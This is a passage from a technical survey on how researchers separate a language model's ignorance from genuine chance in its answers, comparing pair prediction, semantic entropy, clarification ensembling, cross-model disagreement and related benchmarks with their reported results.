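One toss of a fair coin gives no information about the next. If one person who looked up the birth dates says yes, another will too. One head from a coin of unknown bias makes it somewhat more likely that the coin favours heads, and the earlier formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss is also heads.

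A model is second-order calibrated if, for every group of inputs it can't tell apart, it gives the correct average of the true probabilities and the correct variances and covariances around that average. Johnson and colleagues' main theorem is that a model is second-order calibrated on single answers exactly when it is calibrated, in the ordinary sense, on pairs. Pair prediction therefore avoids the problem that Bengs and colleagues found. An ordinary proper scoring rule works on pairs because states of knowledge with different variances give pairs different probabilities. The method recovers enough of the second-order distribution to tell the coin from the births, though not the whole distribution.

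The theorem also guarantees that if a calibrated model reports a variance v, its probability is off by √(v/β) or more in at most a share β of cases. For example, if it gives coins a 50 per cent probability of heads with a variance of 0.0005, at least 95 per cent of those coins have a true probability of heads between 40 and 60 per cent. A second guarantee limits statistical hallucinations, Johnson and colleagues' term for answers that the source would never give. Their share is at most one minus the average confidence. For the birth question this limit is 50 per cent, which is exactly how often a guess would be wrong.

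The two answers have to be independent. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, extend pair prediction to numerical answers and also show that if a developer has only one answer per question and uses it twice, the model learns to copy the first answer. Even for a fair coin, it would then predict heads after heads with certainty, and the variance would attribute all the uncertainty to ignorance.

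The method measures only how well a model has learned the source of its answers, and that source may be wrong. If all the experts share a mistake, a model that has learned the mistake gains nothing from peeking at one of their answers, so it appears knowledgeable. If two doctors are both guessing about a scan, their disagreement counts as chance, even if a better scan would show the answer.

### Results with small models

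Johnson and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The models had to predict the share of people who chose each label. The researchers compared the squared error that each model predicted for its own probabilities with the actual squared error. A network design that accounts for how far an image lies from the training data had a calibration error of 0.048 on this measure with its usual method of estimating ignorance. Training the same design on pairs reduced the error to 0.009, with the same accuracy of 94.9 per cent.

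A harder version of the task added classes and scrambled the middle of each image. The ensemble was a group of eight separately trained networks whose disagreement served as a sign of ignorance. Its squared error rose from 0.053 to 0.148 on the harder task, but its own estimate of that error stayed at 0.014, because networks with the same weakness can agree with each other and still be wrong. The pair-trained network's estimate rose from 0.054 to 0.153, close to its actual error, which rose from 0.052 to 0.150.

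The second experiment used a setup closer to a chatbot. A language model with 19 million parameters learned to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with any of several true statements, and it saw early digits more often than late ones. It had not learned digit 2,506. For that digit, it gave "That's the number six" a probability of about 1.0 per cent at first and 3.3 per cent once it had seen the same sentence as a first answer. Confidence is the first probability divided by the second, which here is 0.29. The probability of "That's an even number" rose from 2.5 to 4.8 per cent, for a confidence of 0.53. Both sentences were improbable at first, partly because there are many ways to describe a digit, but the division removes most of the effect of wording.

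If the model had considered all ten digits equally likely and made full use of the first answer, the two confidences would have been 0.1 and 0.5. So the figure for "six" is rather high, which could mean that the model leaned towards six or that it copied too little. Overall, the share of false statements was usually at or slightly below the limit in the theorem. When answers were filtered by this confidence, the share of false statements left was similar to or smaller than when they were filtered by the probability of the sentence or by how many sampled answers agreed in meaning. The method sometimes failed visibly, giving confidences above 1, which are impossible for a calibrated model. A few reached 10,000 or more, mostly when the first answer was garbled.

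In the third experiment, a model with 85 million parameters imitated experts to learn to cross a grid that contained a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model could see it only half the time. Plain imitation would have led the model to cross at random when it couldn't see the patch. With a rule that rejected any path whose confidence differed from 1 by more than 0.05, the model crossed the lake when the patch was visible and went around it when the patch was hidden.

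### More than two answers

Pairs of answers reveal the average and the variance of the true probabilities, but different second-order distributions can share both. Suppose a model assigns probability 2/3 to a question being about a fair coin and 1/3 to it being about a fixed fact. After one yes, the probability of another is 2/3, just as for the coin of unknown bias, but the ignorance is 0.33 bits instead of 0.28. Triples of answers don't separate the two cases either. Sets of four do, but only slightly, since the probability that all four answers are yes is 0.208 for the mixture of coin and fact and 0.200 for the coin of unknown bias.

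Ahdritz and colleagues generalize the method to any number of answers, k. They call a model higher-order calibrated if each second-order distribution it outputs matches the mix of true probabilities among the inputs that receive it. For such a model, the estimate of chance is correct on average over those inputs, and the estimate of ignorance measures how much their true probabilities differ. On yes-or-no questions, a model with k answers per input can get within about 1/√k of this ideal, plus any error in predicting the sets of answers. Pairs are enough to separate ignorance from chance when uncertainty is measured by the Brier score, but measuring it by entropy requires more answers.

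A developer can also add the method to a finished model. The developer groups inputs that get similar predictions, collects k answers for each of many inputs in a group, and uses the observed mix of answers as that group's second-order distribution. In a test on CIFAR-10H, the estimates of chance became more accurate as k grew, and using more than two answers clearly helped. The images with the highest share of ignorance mostly showed objects that people recognized easily, but from odd angles or in tight crops. Those with the highest share of chance were mostly blurred or ambiguous, but they included a clear picture of a cat in someone's arms, which labellers disagreed about.

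The amount of data needed rises quickly with the number of possible answers. By the formula of Ahdritz and colleagues, about 1,000 pairs per group are enough to estimate the mix to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence on a yes-or-no question. With ten possible labels, the figure is about 8,200 pairs, or about 278,000 sets if each input gets five answers instead of two. Chatbots can give far more than ten different answers, so this version of the method isn't practical for free text without first reducing replies to a few categories.

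### Why ordinary text has few usable pairs

Most of the text that language models learn from doesn't contain two independent answers to the same prompt, because a passage usually has only one continuation. Many pages may state the same birth date, but their writers often copied it from one another, and people who reply in a forum have usually read the earlier replies. As Foglia and colleagues show, a copied answer makes chance look like ignorance. Some questions can't have a second answer at all. Ahdritz and colleagues mention health outcomes, which happen once per patient, and next year's election will also happen only once.

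Ordinary text does contain some repetition that helps. Training on a document that lists many tosses of one coin rewards a model for adjusting its prediction as the tosses accumulate, and Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did this fairly well. Iterative prompting, which puts earlier answers into the prompt of an existing model, relies on the same skill carrying over to questions about obscure people, but nothing ensures that it will.

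Developers can also create pairs deliberately by asking two experts the same question, and Foglia and colleagues point out that experimental scientists routinely repeat their measurements. A large model can answer the same prompt many times to train a smaller one, but the smaller model then learns when it doesn't know what the large model would answer, and the large model's own guesses count as chance. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs only for the final stage of training, which would need far less data. They expect the method to work for large models, but the largest one in their experiments was tiny compared with those behind current chatbots.

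### Is the softmax to blame?

Some people argue that the softmax makes it impossible for a language model to distinguish ignorance from chance. The model's probabilities have to add up to one, so ignorance and chance can both appear only as probability spread over several tokens.

A single next-token distribution cannot show whether a model's uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance, but the same is true of any output layer that produces one probability distribution. The softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In principle that level could reflect ignorance, but the training penalty does not encourage this because it depends only on the probabilities.

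The argument fails once a model produces more than one distribution. Johnson and colleagues' pair-trained models also use a softmax, but their predictions differ between ignorance and chance after they see a first answer. A chatbot can also write that a fair coin is unpredictable or that it doesn't remember two birth dates, and it generates each token of those sentences from a softmax. Such a sentence may not reflect the model's actual state, because a model can learn the wording as a habit. The network's internal activations, computed before the softmax, may also differ even when the final probabilities are equal, and probes look for such differences.

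Replacing the output layer doesn't solve the problem by itself. Johnson and colleagues tested evidential deep learning on CIFAR-10H. This method outputs a second-order distribution instead of a single set of probabilities, but it learns from single labels with the kind of loss that Bengs and colleagues criticized. Its second-order calibration error was 0.377, the highest of the methods tested and about forty times that of the best pair-trained network.

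## Estimating ignorance and chance from sampled answers

Pair prediction needs training data that few developers have, and people who use a chatbot through its website can't retrain it. They can ask it the same question repeatedly, though, and researchers have developed several methods that compare the replies. These methods differ mainly in what changes between replies. Some vary only the random choice of tokens, while others also vary the wording of the question, the model, or the earlier answers in the prompt.

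### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy keeps the question and the model fixed, so only the random choice of tokens varies. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, compute it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model makes this judgement.
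3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy of the groups.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three wordings is 1.36 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1. The entropy is then 0.47 bits, which better reflects the model's uncertainty about the capital.

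Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, an open model from Meta with 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where a supplied passage contains the answer. Counting the groups gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

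Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version of semantic entropy that needs only the text of the answers, because it replaces the probabilities with the share of samples in each group. They use semantic entropy to find confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of the wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

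Neither version divides the total into ignorance and chance, and Farquhar and colleagues say they don't try to. The total works well on trivia because almost every question has an answer on record, so most of the variation comes from ignorance. But a model would score one bit both when it simulates a fair coin flip and when it guesses evenly between two birth dates. If it were asked for a prime below 20 and picked one at random, it would score three bits even though every answer would be correct.

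The grouping can also introduce uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The program put these in different groups because the year doesn't imply the day, so it flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

### Varying the question

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the model fixed and changes the question. One language model writes several clarified versions of a question, and the same model or another one answers each version ten times. The method then groups the answers by meaning and compares the variation between versions with the variation within each version.

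Suppose someone asks when a film came out. It had its premiere at a festival in May and reached cinemas in June, and the question could equally well be about either. When the question specifies the festival, the model answers May 90 per cent of the time and June 10 per cent. When it specifies cinemas, the percentages are reversed. Averaged over the two readings, each month has a probability of 50 per cent, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Within each reading the entropy is only 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the reading and the answer:

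H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, C)]

1 bit = 0.53 bits + 0.47 bits

Here x is the original question, Y is the answer and C is the clarification. Hou and colleagues call the first part aleatoric because it comes from ambiguity in the question. The second part is the uncertainty that remains once the question is clear. They say it can serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty if ambiguity is the only source of chance, but they acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition, and they focus on the first part.

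The researchers tested the ambiguity score with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google queries that annotators have marked as ambiguous or clear. With clarifications written by GPT-4, the score separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. They also imitated an ensemble of models by varying the worked examples in the prompt, but the aleatoric score from that approach reached only 0.54. On a set of instructions they had deliberately made ambiguous, the clarification method reached 0.81.

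The method depends heavily on the clarifications. When Hou and colleagues used clarifications from the datasets' own annotations, the AUROC rose to 0.90 on AmbigQA and 0.97 on the instructions. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading a Wikipedia page or two. If the clarifying model has no information about the film's festival premiere, it won't generate that reading, and the whole bit will count as ignorance. Conversely, a supposed clarification of the birth question that mentions one person's century reveals part of the answer, so some of the model's ignorance would count as ambiguity.

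Small samples can cause a similar error. Suppose a model is guessing evenly among ten possible years, and the clarifying model produces ten paraphrases of an already clear question. If the model answers each paraphrase ten times, some years will come up more often for one paraphrase than for another by chance. The formula would give about 0.7 bits of ambiguity on average, though the true figure is zero.

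An overseer who learns that a question is ambiguous still has to find out what to ask the user. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) divides the ambiguity score among the phrases that cause it. In one example, the question is whether a suited man who entered "the bank" was there to deposit money. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank. Settling one ambiguity can partly settle the other, because a man at a riverbank is unlikely to be there for a robbery.

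Their program clarifies the phrases in every combination and gives each phrase its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all possible orders of clarification. Suppose clarifying the man alone removes 0.4 bits, clarifying the bank alone removes 0.2 and clarifying both removes 0.8. Clarifying the man contributes 0.4 bits if done first and 0.6 if done second, for an average of 0.5. The average for the bank is 0.3, and the two shares add up to the full 0.8. Lee and colleagues report better detection of ambiguity than earlier methods on AmbigQA and on a second set of ambiguous sentences. They also used the method to find vague statements in medical conversations.

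### Measuring similarity by degrees

Grouping forces a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. Descriptions of a temperature as "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate" would form three groups, as far apart as three unrelated answers. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, avoid this with a method called Spectral Uncertainty. It varies the clarification and keeps the model fixed, and it assigns the labels in the same way as Hou and colleagues. The steps are:

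1. Ask a strong model for up to ten clarifications of the question.
2. Sample ten answers to each clarification.
3. Turn every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the similarity of each pair of answers.
4. Arrange the similarities in a table, divide by the number of answers, and compute the entropy of the table's eigenvalues. Do this once for all the answers together and once for each clarification.

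The eigenvalues summarize the table and add up to one, as probabilities do. For two answers with similarity k, they are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. The entropy is therefore 1 bit if the answers are unrelated (k = 0) and zero if they are identical (k = 1). If the similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. The average entropy within each clarification counts as ignorance, and the rest of the total entropy counts as chance.

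Walha and colleagues give the example of asking who has won the most World Series titles in baseball, which could refer to a team or a player. If the model always names the Yankees when asked about teams and Yogi Berra when asked about players, all the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity of the question.

With Microsoft's Phi-4 as the answering model, the method detected ambiguity on AmbigQA with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for clarification ensembling. On the ambiguous instructions, the figures were 0.86 and 0.72. The advantage on AmbigQA almost disappeared with the larger LLaMA 4 Maverick, at 0.604 against 0.595. The total score also predicted wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Phi-4 on TriviaQA. These tests cover the ambiguity and total scores, but they don't show how well the remaining score, the one an overseer most needs, measures ignorance. The method also takes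 a lot of computation, since one question can require a hundred answers.

### Varying the model

Cross-model disagreement keeps the question fixed and changes the model. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, choose one model as the reference and compare its answers with each other and with those of similar models. If s is the similarity of two answers, then

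chance = 1 − average s between two answers from the reference model,

total = 1 − average s between an answer from the reference model and one from the comparison group,

ignorance = total − chance.

Suppose two models answer the film question without any clarification. The first answers May 90 per cent of the time and June otherwise, and the second answers June 90 per cent of the time and May otherwise. Let s be 1 if two answers name the same month and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the same model agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so chance is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. An answer from the first model agrees with one from the second with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the total is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 and ignorance is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

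Measured by entropy, the two models give the same figures as the two readings did. Their average prediction has 1 bit, of which 0.53 comes from the difference between the models and 0.47 remains within each of them. But the labels are reversed:

| | Two readings, one model | Two models, one question |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two (0.53 bits) | Chance | Ignorance |
| Variation left within each (0.47 bits) | Ignorance | Chance |

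Both sets of labels depend on an assumption about the variation that remains. The right-hand column follows the standard Bayesian decomposition, in which chance is whatever variation would remain if one knew the model's parameters exactly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) also presents this decomposition. The definition makes sense for a simple model of a coin, whose only parameter is the coin's bias. But a chatbot could still guess at a birth date even if one knew all its parameters. Its answers would vary because the date isn't stored in them, even though the date itself is fixed.

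Other authors do count that variation as ignorance. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) write that a model tends to spread its probability more evenly when it doesn't know an answer, and they call this epistemic. Lee and colleagues use the same formula as Hou and colleagues but describe the remaining 0.47 bits as "irreducible", perhaps because outside users of a chatbot can't change its parameters. Three papers can describe the same variation in a model's answers as chance, as ignorance or as something nobody can reduce. An overseer who uses one of these scores has to check what varied in the calculation before relying on the score's name.

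### The coin and the birth dates again

The next table applies the formulas to simple cases, assuming perfect sampling, a yes-or-no birth question and a comparison group without the reference model.

| Case | Semantic entropy | Clarification ensembling | Cross-model disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 bit in total | 1 bit of ignorance | Chance 0.5, ignorance 0 |
| Birth question, all models guess evenly | 1 bit in total | 1 bit of ignorance | Chance 0.5, ignorance 0 |
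| Film question, all models know both dates | 1 bit in total | 1 bit of chance | Chance 0.5, ignorance 0 |
| Birth question, one model always wrong, the others always right | 0 bits | 0 bits | Chance 0, ignorance 1 |
| Birth question, all models always wrong | 0 bits | 0 bits | Chance 0, ignorance 0 |

None of the three methods separates the coin question from the birth question when the models guess evenly. Clarification ensembling attributes the uncertainty in both to ignorance, because both questions are already clear. Cross-model disagreement attributes it to chance, because every model gives the same even mixture of answers.

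Real models often guess unevenly, which helps cross-model disagreement detect ignorance. If one model leans towards yes on the birth question and another towards no, the ignorance score rises, as it should. But models can also favour one side when they simulate a coin flip. GPT-4o chose heads in 85 per cent of the flips that Jang and colleagues requested. If a second model favoured tails just as strongly, the ignorance score for a fair coin would be 0.49.

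The score can also fall below zero. Suppose the reference model splits its answers 60/40, while the other models always give its more common answer. Its answers then agree with theirs 60 per cent of the time but with each other only 52 per cent, so its ignorance score is −0.08. The score is useful as a measure of how far a model's answers differ from those of its peers, beyond its own variation, but it does not measure how much knowledge the model lacks.

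### Putting earlier answers in the prompt

Iterative prompting keeps the model and the question fixed but changes the text before the next answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a version in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). As Hamidieh and colleagues describe it, a program repeatedly asks the model the same question, adds the model's previous responses to the prompt, and measures how inconsistent the resulting probabilities are. The method treats a large shift in these probabilities as ignorance.

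The idea resembles the pair prediction of Johnson and colleagues, but it works with an existing model. In the ideal case it separates the coin from the birth dates in the same way, because an earlier answer should change the model's probabilities for the birth question but not for the coin.

This works only if the model treats the earlier answer as if it came from someone who had looked up the dates. But the answer is the model's own guess, so it contains no new information about the dates. A model that took this into account would have no reason to change its probabilities, and its ignorance would look like chance. A model that tends to repeat whatever is in the prompt would change its probabilities even for a coin toss, which would be mistaken for ignorance.

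Hamidieh and colleagues report gains over ordinary consistency scores mainly on questions with several right answers, and little benefit on standard questions with only one. This is to be expected, because when each question has one recorded answer, most of the variation in the sampled answers already comes from ignorance, so there is little harmless variation to remove.

### Errors that don't vary

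Every method that relies on variation in one model's answers is prone to missing confident errors. If a model gives the same wrong date 99 per cent of the time, ten samples will all agree about 90 per cent of the time, and the measured entropy will then be zero. Splitting that entropy into ignorance and chance doesn't help, because neither part can be negative, so both must be zero. Clarifying the question helps only if the new wording happens to change the answer.

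Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit, saying that semantic entropy targets arbitrary errors and doesn't address cases where training has made a model consistently wrong. Because semantic entropy outperformed a classifier that could in principle detect both kinds of error, they suggest that arbitrary errors are a large share of the total.

Cross-model disagreement can detect a confident error if the other models don't share it. Hamidieh and colleagues tested it with Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. The ten tasks included trivia, mathematics, translation and summaries. To compare the scores fairly, they computed each from ten answers, using two from each model for the total score and all ten from a single model for the consistency score.

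The researchers pooled the tasks and picked out the 5 per cent of cases in which the reference model's answers varied least. Among these, wrong answers disagreed with the other models' answers clearly more than right answers did. The total score also beat the consistency score on average on every task. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, by 0.14 on CoQA and by 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

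Hamidieh and colleagues also measured how many errors remain as a system declines to answer more of the questions it is least sure about. By this measure, the ignorance score did worse than the chance score on seven of the ten tasks, while their sum did best on all ten. If variation within a model were really chance, it should predict errors poorly on questions with recorded answers. Its success suggests that much of this variation is ignorance.

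Disagreement between models is also hard to interpret when a task has many acceptable answers. Two good summaries of an article can differ greatly, and the ignorance score was poor at separating good summaries from bad ones. The score worked best on tasks such as translation, where the models usually agreed when they were right and gave different answers when they were wrong.

### When models share an error

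The formula for ignorance makes the strong assumption that the average of the comparison models' answers matches the true distribution. If the models all make the same mistake, the average is wrong too, and the last row of the table applies. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that using models with similar training data or designs can make the score too low.

Hamidieh and colleagues chose models from different companies to get a range of answers, but these models are still trained on much of the same text, so they can all repeat the same popular misconception. The gain was small on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers, but shared errors may be another reason.

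A comparison model can help without being better than the reference model. With Mistral-7B as the reference, adding one model less than half its size improved the AUROC, though larger and more capable models helped more on TriviaQA. If the models disagree, either at least one of them is wrong or the question allows more than one answer, and the overseer still has to look up which it is.

### Is it only clustering?

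Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, that these methods are forms of clustering and so measure whether a model is consistent rather than whether it is right. Clustering algorithms group items by similarity without being told which groups are correct. Semantic entropy does this explicitly when it groups answers by meaning. Other methods do it indirectly, by building a network of similar answers and estimating how many separate meanings it contains.

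Chen and colleagues extend the argument to methods that ask a model whether its own answer is true. In one model, the internal states accompanying a confident "true" were separate from those accompanying a doubtful one, which they take as evidence of clustering. This part of their argument is weaker because a network has to represent high and low scores differently to output them, so even a score that tracked the truth perfectly could produce the same separation.

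They also found that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. From a set of science questions, they listed the 10 per cent that each method rated most uncertain. The lists for semantic entropy and the model's judgement of its own answers shared about 15 per cent of their questions (a Jaccard similarity of 0.08), not far above the 10 per cent that two random lists would share. The scores also depend on settings such as temperature. Near a temperature of zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so a method that relies on variation can do no better than guessing.

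Chen and colleagues argue that a safeguard has to separate right answers from wrong ones. One reply is that an uncertainty score is supposed to measure what a model believes, so high confidence in a false belief is an accurate report. Chen and colleagues accept that measuring belief is useful in research, but their argument is stronger for an overseer. If a model consistently makes a mistake that a dictionary would correct, it is ignorant in the sense that matters for deciding whether to step in.

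Another reply is that published tests report high AUROC values. Chen and colleagues answer that these averages mostly reflect easy cases, in which the model is either right and consistent or wrong and visibly unsure. They propose measuring what share of errors a method catches when it may raise false alarms on fewer than 0.1 per cent of correct answers. This test would be much harder and would require larger datasets. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 test questions from each collection, so a single false alarm would exceed the limit.

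The criticism is right about steady errors, but consistency is still useful because an AUROC of 0.79 means that variation is a sign of error on ordinary factual questions. The criticism also doesn't apply to groups of separate models, which Chen and colleagues explicitly exempt but dismiss as too expensive for most developers to train and run. Hamidieh and colleagues avoid the training cost by using existing models, and they get their gains without increasing the number of answers. But they compare a model only with other models, so they miss mistakes that all the models share, just as sampling a single model misses mistakes it repeats.

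### Comparing a model with a better version of itself

Bakman and colleagues start from a definition that does include confident errors. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the true distribution P* and the model's distribution P, which splits into two parts:

−Σ P*(y) log P(y) = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

The first part, the entropy of the true distribution, measures chance. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures ignorance. It is zero when the model's probabilities are correct and grows as they move away from the truth. If a model gives heads a probability of 50 per cent on a fair coin toss, there is 1 bit of chance and no ignorance. The birth question has a fixed answer, so there is no chance, and a model that gives the correct answer 50 per cent has 1 bit of ignorance. If it gives that answer only 1 per cent, its ignorance is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

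Nobody can compute these figures without knowing P*, so Bakman and colleagues replace it in three steps:

1. They let an ideal version of the same model stand in for the truth. It has the same parameters, but its prompt contains the best possible instructions.
2. They prove that the divergence between the two versions is at most a constant times the distance between their final internal activations.
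3. They describe that distance as a set of gaps in meaningful features, and keep the three that they expect to matter most.

The method is applied to questions about a supplied document. The three features are whether the model relies on the document instead of its memory, understands the document, and is honest. A small set of labelled examples is enough to find a direction in the activations for each feature. After that, the method needs only three simple calculations on the activations for each response, without repeated answers.

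Bakman and colleagues judge the method by its prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well a system removes errors by rejecting its least certain answers. The method beat approaches that use no labelled examples by up to 16 points, and approaches trained on the same number of examples by up to 13. It also generalized to new kinds of questions better than one of the trained approaches did.

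The replacement steps lose much of the definition's appeal. The ideal prompt has to be the same for all questions, so it can't contain every fact the model failed to learn. If a birth date is missing from the parameters, the ideal version of the model may lack it too, and the gap between the actual and ideal versions would not reveal the ignorance. This matters less when the document contains the answer. The honesty feature raises a different problem, because a model that tells users what they want to hear may know the right answer. The tests also measure only how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, so they don't show whether it can distinguish chance in a coin flip from ignorance of a birth date.

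## Tests in which the true odds are known

Most of the good results for semantic entropy and similar scores come from trivia questions. Almost every trivia question has one recorded answer, so nearly all the uncertainty is ignorance, and a score that mixes ignorance with chance can do as well as one that separates them. Testing whether a score separates them requires questions whose right answers have a known distribution, or events with known odds, and few benchmarks contain either.

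### Why one right answer makes the test easy

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) explains the good results mathematically. It measures ignorance as Bakman and colleagues do, by how far the model's distribution is from the true one. When only one answer is right, this distance is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. High entropy on such questions therefore always means ignorance. For example, a model that splits its probability evenly between two answers gives the right one at most 50 per cent, so it has at least one bit of ignorance.

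Low entropy is a weaker sign because the model may be confidently wrong, though a low average penalty limits how often this can happen. Suppose the average penalty is 0.33 bits, and on half of the questions the model gives its top answer a probability of at least 90 per cent. Each mistake on those questions adds a penalty of at least 3.3 bits, so the model can be wrong on at most a fifth of them. Similar reasoning applies to disagreement between models, because their mutual information can't exceed the entropy of their average prediction.

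These guarantees no longer hold when a question can have several right answers. Any distribution a model gives might be exactly the true one, in which case the ignorance is zero. Or the only right answer might be the one the model gave the lowest probability, and then the ignorance is at least log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible answers. No score computed from the distribution alone can separate these two cases, just as none could separate the coin question from the birth question. Disagreement between models can't separate them either. If three models are each certain of a different answer, they disagree as much as possible, but their average is exactly right if the three answers are equally common.

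Tomov and colleagues add that the problem comes from not knowing how much chance there is. If every question had eight equally common answers, entropy would still be informative, but lower entropy would indicate a larger error, because a model that always gave the same answer would be furthest from the truth.

### Counting answers in Wikipedia

To test this on real questions, the researchers needed reference distributions. They started from two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, and used English Wikipedia to estimate how common each accepted answer is:

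1. A language model rewrites each question to ask for a single answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"
2. A program finds passages that contain both the question's main keyword and an accepted answer.
3. Another language model keeps only the passages that state the fact in question.
4. Each answer's share of the remaining passages becomes its reference probability.

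For the fire triangle, the program counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, it counted 188 for Elsa (67 per cent) and 91 for Anna (33 per cent). The new versions, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, have 468 and 2,553 questions respectively. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

Tomov and colleagues tested seven scores on three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, each with and without instruction training. Four of the scores use the model's outputs, two are probes, and the last is the mutual information across all three models. They graded each score by the probability that it correctly ranks two questions by the model's ignorance, so guessing gets 0.5, as with AUROC. The table shows some of the results for Gemma 3 12B without instruction training; the last row combines it with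 the other two models.

| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Across all models and scores, grades ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 on TriviaQA but only from 0.49 to 0.65 on MAQA*. They were slightly higher on AmbigQA*, where many reference distributions are close to certainty. Iterative prompting, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues designed for questions with several right answers, did little better than the other scores. On the questions with the widest spread of answers, many scores did worse than guessing.

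The problem was worse in larger models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the grade for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the answers and guess widely, so their entropy still reflects ignorance. Large models come closer to the reference distribution, and more of their remaining variety is harmless.

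The benchmark assumes that a model should reproduce the reference distribution, which is one of its weaknesses. A model that always names Elsa is always right, but the benchmark assigns it about 1.3 bits of ignorance because it never names Anna. Instruction-trained models often give the same answer in nearly every sample. Tomov and colleagues regard this as a failure, but an overseer would have nothing to correct. The benchmark's weakness explains only part of the result, since the scores also fell for models without instruction training, whose answers vary more.

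### One question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) avoids the problem by grading each answer as right or wrong. Its dataset has 539 sets of three related questions, drafted by GPT-5 and checked by people. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third is ambiguous because it leaves out something essential. For example, a question about the first club to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup refers to them only as "all three of those tournaments".

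The study applied 16 uncertainty methods to five models and graded each method by its prediction-rejection ratio, where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. Semantic density did best on clear questions with one right answer. It measures how much of the probability lies on answers close in meaning to the model's main answer. In the last column, which mixes clear and ambiguous questions, any direct answer to an ambiguous question counts as an error.

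| Method, average of five models | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and ambiguous mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

All 16 methods did worse in both of the harder settings, but for opposite reasons. When a question has several right answers, as with the primes below 20, the model spreads its probability over them, so each one looks like a guess and the scores come out too high.

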